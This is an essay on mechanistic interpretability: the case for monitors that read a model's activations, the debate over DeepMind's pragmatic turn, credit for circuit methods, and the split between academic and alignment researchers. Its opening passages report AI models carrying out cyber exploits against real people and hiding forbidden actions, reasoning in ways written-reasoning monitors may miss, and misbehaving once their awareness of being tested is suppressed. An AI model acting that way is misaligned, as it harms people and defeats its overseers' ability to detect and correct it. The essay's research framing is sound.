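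Anthropic wants monitors that inspect a model's activations directly, partly because reading its outputs and written reasoning may stop being enough. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

Another reason is that models have actually misbehaved. Lindsey mentions cyber exploits against real people and systems, and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators of such incidents need to know what the model was "thinking" at the time and what in its situation drove the decision, which are questions about its internals. The team also continues basic research on model cognition and on how training generalises.

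### Truth, urgency and the case for continuing

Some of these reasons, such as approximation errors, self-repair and features spread across layers, concern whether circuit explanations can be true and complete. New evidence could weaken them. For instance, if Cammarata is right that most neurons are already readable, researchers may be able to avoid autoencoders and the errors they introduce, though self-repair would remain a problem.

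Other reasons concern urgency. Short timelines, unwritten reasoning and real incidents would justify a change of priorities even if reverse engineering worked perfectly but took twenty years. They are not evidence that a published circuit is wrong. The results on Sonnet 4.5 and on classifiers fit neither group, because they show that understanding was unnecessary or unhelpful for particular tasks.

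Critics of the DeepMind post mostly objected to its approach to choosing research. One commenter argued that asking in advance how research will be useful steers people away from the deepest discoveries, since Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how theirs would be used. These are selective examples, because people rarely remember the curious researchers whose work led nowhere. Another commenter replied to the first that the vast majority of progress comes from modest steps. A third, who had doubted mechanistic interpretability for years, thought its disappointing results were entirely foreseeable.

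The forum post *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects more specifically that interpretability methods take more resources and have to compete with simpler methods that don't look inside the model. The work that survives is then whatever outscored the simpler methods, which may not be the work that produced understanding.

The strongest argument for continuing circuit analysis comes from an example in DeepMind's own *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. When researchers suppress a model's awareness of being tested by subtracting a direction from its activations, and the model starts to misbehave, they need to know whether they have revealed its usual behaviour or caused the misbehaviour by disturbing the activations. The paper calls this a core difficulty. Measuring another success rate won't settle this. Researchers have to trace what the subtracted direction feeds into and predict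 what else should change if they have revealed the model's usual behaviour, which is a task for circuit analysis even if only part of the circuit is needed.

The two positions differ less in practice than the word "pivot" suggests. DeepMind's team accepts a falsifiable prediction about a model's behaviour as a practical task if the question matters for safety. Gao and colleagues' prediction that long lists would cause bracket errors was falsifiable, but it concerned a harmless behaviour in a model trained to be easy to interpret.

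## How credit is divided

OpenAI researchers named circuit analysis, but academics developed its main causal test. Researchers at Redwood Research, a non-profit, and the University of California, Berkeley, found the best-known circuit in a pretrained language model. These origins are easy to confuse, and GPT-5 wrongly attributed that circuit to Anthropic.

Even a single method can be hard to attribute. Nanda writes in *Attribution Patching* that the technique began as a project at Anthropic in February and March 2022, where Olah suggested looking at gradient-based approximations. Nanda left before the project was complete and wrote it up in his own time, which is how other researchers learned of the method.

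### Who contributed what

The table separates seven kinds of contribution and shows where the contributors worked at the time. It covers the main starting points but leaves out most later refinements.

| Kind of credit | Contribution | People | Affiliation at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the agenda | The circuits programme and the term "mechanistic interpretability" (2020) | Olah, Cammarata and colleagues | OpenAI |
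| Mathematical tools | Logit lens (2020) | nostalgebraist | Independent |
| | QK and OV circuits (2021) | Elhage and colleagues | Anthropic |
| | Causal abstraction of networks (2021) | Geiger, Lu and colleagues | Stanford |
| Causal methods | Activation patching (2020) | Vig and colleagues | Palo Alto Research Center, Harvard, Technion, Tel Aviv University |
| | Interchange interventions (2020) | Geiger and colleagues | Stanford, Allen Institute for AI |
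| | Path patching (2022) | Wang, Variengien and colleagues | Redwood Research, UC Berkeley |
| | Causal scrubbing (2022) | Chan and colleagues | Redwood Research |
| First worked circuits | Verb agreement in a recurrent network (2019) | Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues | NeuroSpin, Facebook AI Research, University of Amsterdam |
| | Curve detection in an image model (2020–21) | Cammarata, Goh, Olah and colleagues | OpenAI |
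| | Induction heads (2021) | Elhage and colleagues | Anthropic |
| | Indirect object identification (2022) | Wang, Variengien and colleagues | Redwood Research, UC Berkeley |
| | Modular addition (2023) | Nanda, Chan and colleagues | Independent, UC Berkeley |
| Automation | Attribution patching (begun 2022) | Nanda | Anthropic, then independent |
| | ACDC (2023) | Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues | University College London, Cambridge, FAR AI, Redwood Research |
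| | EAP-IG (2024) | Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov | University of Amsterdam, Technion |
| Scale | Multiple choice in Chinchilla (2023) | Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues | Google DeepMind |
| | Attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku (2025) | Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues | Anthropic |
| Shared software | Lucid (2018) | Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues | Google |
| | TransformerLens (2022) | Nanda | Independent |
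| | *circuit-tracer* (2025) | Anthropic fellows and Decode Research | Anthropic, Decode Research |

Lakretz and colleagues described the first circuit, if one counts a circuit whose connections they did not test. The earliest circuit in the table that links parts of a transformer is Anthropic's induction heads.

The companies took the lead in scale because their researchers could study large models that the companies had trained, while researchers elsewhere had to work on models with public weights, which until recently were much smaller.

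Credit for software is easy to overlook, because people use tools far more often than they discuss who made them. Nelson Elhage built Garcon, a tool for examining the internals of large models, with help from colleagues at Anthropic. Anthropic described it publicly but did not release it with the framework paper. In *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, Nanda says that Garcon heavily inspired TransformerLens, his free library for saving and changing a model's activations. Alan Cooney's CircuitsVis, a library for interactive diagrams, is a modified version of PySvelte, which Olah wrote and Anthropic released. EleutherAI trained the Pythia models and published snapshots from their training that let outsiders watch circuits form.

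Citations also simplify how the work on a paper was divided. Elhage is the first author of the 2021 framework, but according to its contributions statement, Olah led the project, developed the foundational ideas and discovered induction heads. Olah and Nanda analysed the small models, which Elhage had created. They relied heavily on earlier experiments, many by Elhage and Catherine Olsson, who had characterised dozens of neurons and attention heads. The statement also describes the four researchers' contributions as impossible to disentangle completely.

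### Researchers who changed employers

Olah worked on feature visualisation at Google, helped start the circuits programme at OpenAI and led the transformer framework at Anthropic. Each company can claim part of the field's early history, but Olah and the colleagues who also moved provided much of the continuity.

Nanda worked on the framework at Anthropic, then published his modular-addition research and TransformerLens as an independent researcher, and later joined Google DeepMind. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) lists him there alongside Arthur Conmy, who had worked on ACDC before joining DeepMind.

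Others have left the large laboratories for Goodfire. Its chief scientist, Tom McGrath, worked at DeepMind from 2019 to late 2023, according to his MATS profile (*Thomas McGrath*), and contributed to the papers on the Hydra effect and copy suppression. Goodfire says he founded DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team. Cammarata moved to Goodfire from OpenAI, and his 2026 Goodfire essay arguing against superposition is about a circuit found at OpenAI.

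These moves make corporate claims of credit ambiguous. Goodfire says in *announcing our 50m series a* that its researchers helped found the field and wrote three of its most-cited papers. The first claim is reasonable for individuals such as Cammarata, but the field is older than the company. The people who did the work deserve credit for the ideas, and their employers at the time for the salaries, models and computing that made it possible.

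### Four meanings of "mechanistic"

Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that the word "mechanistic" now often describes who did the research instead of how they did it. They distinguish four uses:

1. **Narrow technical:** research that finds causal mechanisms inside a network.
2. **Broad technical:** any research that describes a network's internals.
3. **Narrow cultural:** any research from the mechanistic interpretability community.
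4. **Broad cultural:** any interpretability research, especially on language models.

Applying these definitions to work described earlier shows how much they differ:

| Research | Narrow technical | Broad technical | Narrow cultural | Broad cultural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lakretz and colleagues' number units | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Clark and colleagues' maps of BERT's attention | no | yes | no | yes |
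| Anthropic's induction heads | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| An academic's saliency map for a text classifier | no | no | no | yes |

Some researchers want an even stricter technical definition, which would require a complete causal path from input to output. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that induction heads alone would not meet it. Researchers would also have to explain how the model recognises the repeated pattern and turns the copied information into a prediction.

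For the third meaning, Saphra and Wiegreffe classify papers by their lead authors' backgrounds. Authors belong to the mechanistic community if they entered the field through it or through the AI alignment community, which works on keeping AI systems' goals in line with people's. They belong to the older community if they have close ties to interpretability researchers in the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). In 2024, the academic Jacob Andreas remarked that the difference seemed to be mainly the authors' social network. The newsletter Mindful Modeler also calls "mechanistic interpretability" a cultural term as well as a technical one.

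According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, the split began as a historical accident. In 2020, machine learning research still centred on images. At that year's International Conference on Machine Learning, over three times as many papers cited the main computer vision conference as cited any conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). Circuit analysis departed from earlier vision research, but when its researchers turned to language models in 2021, they entered an established field with similar aims. The ACL's main conference had given interpretability its own track in 2020.

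Academics soon complained that newcomers were rediscovering old results. Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of the BlackboxNLP workshop, wrote in 2023 that one paper had failed to engage with about five years of relevant research. Andreas joked that it was the time of year when people reinvent probing. Michael Saxon complained more generally about people who study language models without engaging with ACL research.

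These posts show frustration, but they are weak evidence about circuit analysis, because none of the posts whose subject Saphra and Wiegreffe identify is about a circuit. Belinkov criticised a paper about controlling models through their representations, Andreas was writing about probes, and two of the other complaints concerned word meanings and the geometry of representations.

Their comparison of methods makes a stronger case. Language researchers had used sparse codes since at least 2018, years before sparse autoencoders became popular, and had reported in 2020 that single neurons respond to several concepts. They had also learned from experience that tests need proper controls. Without them, some probes appeared to extract more information from random embeddings than from trained ones. Newcomers who don't know this literature may leave out the same controls when they use newer tools.

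### Who introduced activation patching

Activation patching is a good test of the complaint because the papers show clearly who used it first. Vig and colleagues applied it to language models in 2020. Geiger and colleagues used a similar method the same year and cite Vig and colleagues' experiments. Vig and colleagues trace the underlying idea, mediation analysis, to statistical work by Robins and Greenland in 1992 and Pearl in 2001.

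In the 2022 ROME paper, Meng and colleagues used causal tracing, a version of activation patching. They credit Vig and colleagues where they introduce it, and Belinkov co-wrote both papers. But in *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, Nanda described activation patching as "a technique introduced in the ROME paper".

He also classified ROME's method for editing facts as outside mechanistic interpretability, which Saphra and Wiegreffe consider inconsistent. That classification is easier to defend than the attribution, because an edit can succeed without explaining how the model works.

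Nanda later corrected the history in *Attribution Patching*, where he names Vig and colleagues' study as the earliest such work he has seen and says that he first encountered the technique through ROME. Zhang and Nanda cite Vig and colleagues for the technique in their abstract. Slides from the course CS221M use Vig and colleagues' paper to teach activation patching and ROME to teach causal tracing.

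The complaint is therefore justified in this case. But Nanda's mistake transferred credit from one largely academic paper to another, and neither Anthropic nor the online alignment community gained from it. Most likely, he learned the method from a prominent recent paper and did not check where it originated. Readers who learned the field from his guide could easily have repeated the error.

### What the framework paper claimed

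In the 2021 framework paper, Elhage and colleagues credit their predecessors and say near the beginning that they don't claim their conceptual points are new. They acknowledge earlier derivations of their algebra, trace residual connections to Jürgen Schmidhuber's group, and say that investigation of attention patterns probably began with Llion Jones's visualisations.

They also say they follow earlier studies of attention heads, including those that matched heads to grammatical relations. They say their work differs mainly in its goal, which was an end-to-end account of how a model computes its output. They refer readers to a review by Rogers and colleagues for the wider literature on BERT because they could not do justice to it themselves.

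The movement cited existing language researchers from the start, which weakens Saphra and Wiegreffe's claim that it entered language research "without engaging the existing community". The claim is more convincing if it refers to personal contact and shared venues, since the framework appeared on Anthropic's own website instead of at an ACL conference.

Saphra and Wiegreffe also credit the newcomers from the mechanistic community with substantial contributions. They call the mechanistic approach crucial and novel within computer vision. They acknowledge that the work on induction heads went beyond earlier descriptions of individual attention heads by explaining how pairs of heads interact. They also credit the community with making interpretability popular.

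On this evidence, the newcomers contributed to language research mainly by reverse engineering models from their weights and explaining how attention heads combine. Academics had already developed the causal experiments that later researchers needed to test such explanations in larger models. The IOI study used both Anthropic's account of attention heads and a refined form of the academics' patching method.

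### Forums, grants and training programmes

According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, most mechanistic interpretability research until mid-2023 appeared on blogs and forums such as LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. Researchers also discussed it on Discord and Slack, and at invitation-only workshops. Posting online was quick, but many academics did not know these discussions existed. The mechanistic researchers may have mistaken the academics' absence for a lack of interest.

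Safety concerns were another reason to avoid journals and conferences. Some people in the alignment community argued that publishing interpretability research could speed up dangerous AI capabilities, while others wanted more contact with academics. The ACL's preprint policy also discouraged some mechanistic interpretability researchers from submitting papers, though the policy had changed by 2024.

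Newcomers often learned the field from guides written within the new community. Many of these guides started their history of language-model research in 2021 or 2022, after the academic work on agreement, attention heads and patching. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, Bereska and Gavves (2024) described the most accessible introductions as scattered across blogs and lists, and presented their review as the first comprehensive one. Someone who read only those introductions could miss the older literature even if they cited every source mentioned there.

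Training programmes probably had a similar effect. Since 2021, the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars (MATS) programme has been an important route into interpretability for people outside machine learning. Such programmes widened access to the field, but their participants had less exposure to the computational linguistics literature than doctoral students in that subject.

Charities associated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money where it does the most good, have granted millions of dollars for mechanistic interpretability. Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that funding and student interest encouraged academics to adopt the label for work they were already doing. This made the older research easier for the new community to find but made the label less informative.

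None of these sources measures how much any single influence changed citations. Publication on forums can explain why academics missed new results, but it can't explain why forum authors missed academic papers that anyone could read. Guides, mentors and research contacts are a better explanation for why they missed those papers.

### What citation counts can show

Citation counts offer little help in dividing credit for circuit analysis. *From Insights to Actions* (2024) uses them, along with a survey, to study how interpretability has influenced language research, not who developed circuit analysis. No reliable published count appears to compare the two communities' contributions to circuits. Goodfire does not say in its announcement which three of its researchers' papers are among the most cited, or how it counted.

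A better count would still have serious limits. One study discussed in *From Insights to Actions* measured the impact of papers in the ACL's archive, which doesn't cover forum posts or Anthropic's web articles. Another found that most of the papers that researchers cite were published in the previous five years. A typical 2025 paper would therefore mostly cite work from 2020 onwards, so the studies of recurrent networks that began in 2016 would lose citations even if nobody disputed their importance.

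Citation counts also reproduce mistakes in attribution. Anyone who followed Nanda's guide and cited ROME for activation patching added to ROME's count rather than Vig and colleagues'. Citations show which papers researchers found useful or familiar, so they can't establish who had an idea first.

### Whether the divide has narrowed

The two communities work together much more than they did in 2021. In 2023, BlackboxNLP invited mechanistic researchers to a panel where participants discussed the divide. The organisers of the 2024 mechanistic interpretability workshop at ICML included Nanda as well as Atticus Geiger and Mor Geva, whose earlier work came from the academic tradition. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* has authors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Apollo Research, and from universities including MIT, Northeastern and Tel Aviv.

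Both traditions now also share methods. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) describe activation patching, causal scrubbing, sparse autoencoders and circuit analysis all in terms of causal abstraction, and list "mechanistic interpretability" as a keyword. Mueller and colleagues cite work from both traditions in their benchmark, which BlackboxNLP then used for its 2025 competition. The shared benchmark is better evidence of a common field than a list of co-authors, because researchers from either tradition can now compare methods on the same tasks.

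By 2026, many people used "mechanistic interpretability" for almost any study of a model's internals, including work with probes, and some called the original aim of reverse engineering "ambitious" mechanistic interpretability. Publication habits have changed less. Saphra and Wiegreffe observed in 2024 that mechanistic researchers were submitting more work to general machine learning conferences but still mostly avoided natural language processing venues. Anthropic still publishes its main circuit results on its own website.

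Saphra and Wiegreffe also warned that some researchers and funding might leave if the alignment community lost interest in mechanistic interpretability. Google DeepMind and Anthropic have since moved much of their effort to other work. If other safety funders follow, universities and smaller organisations will probably do a larger share of the circuit analysis that remains.
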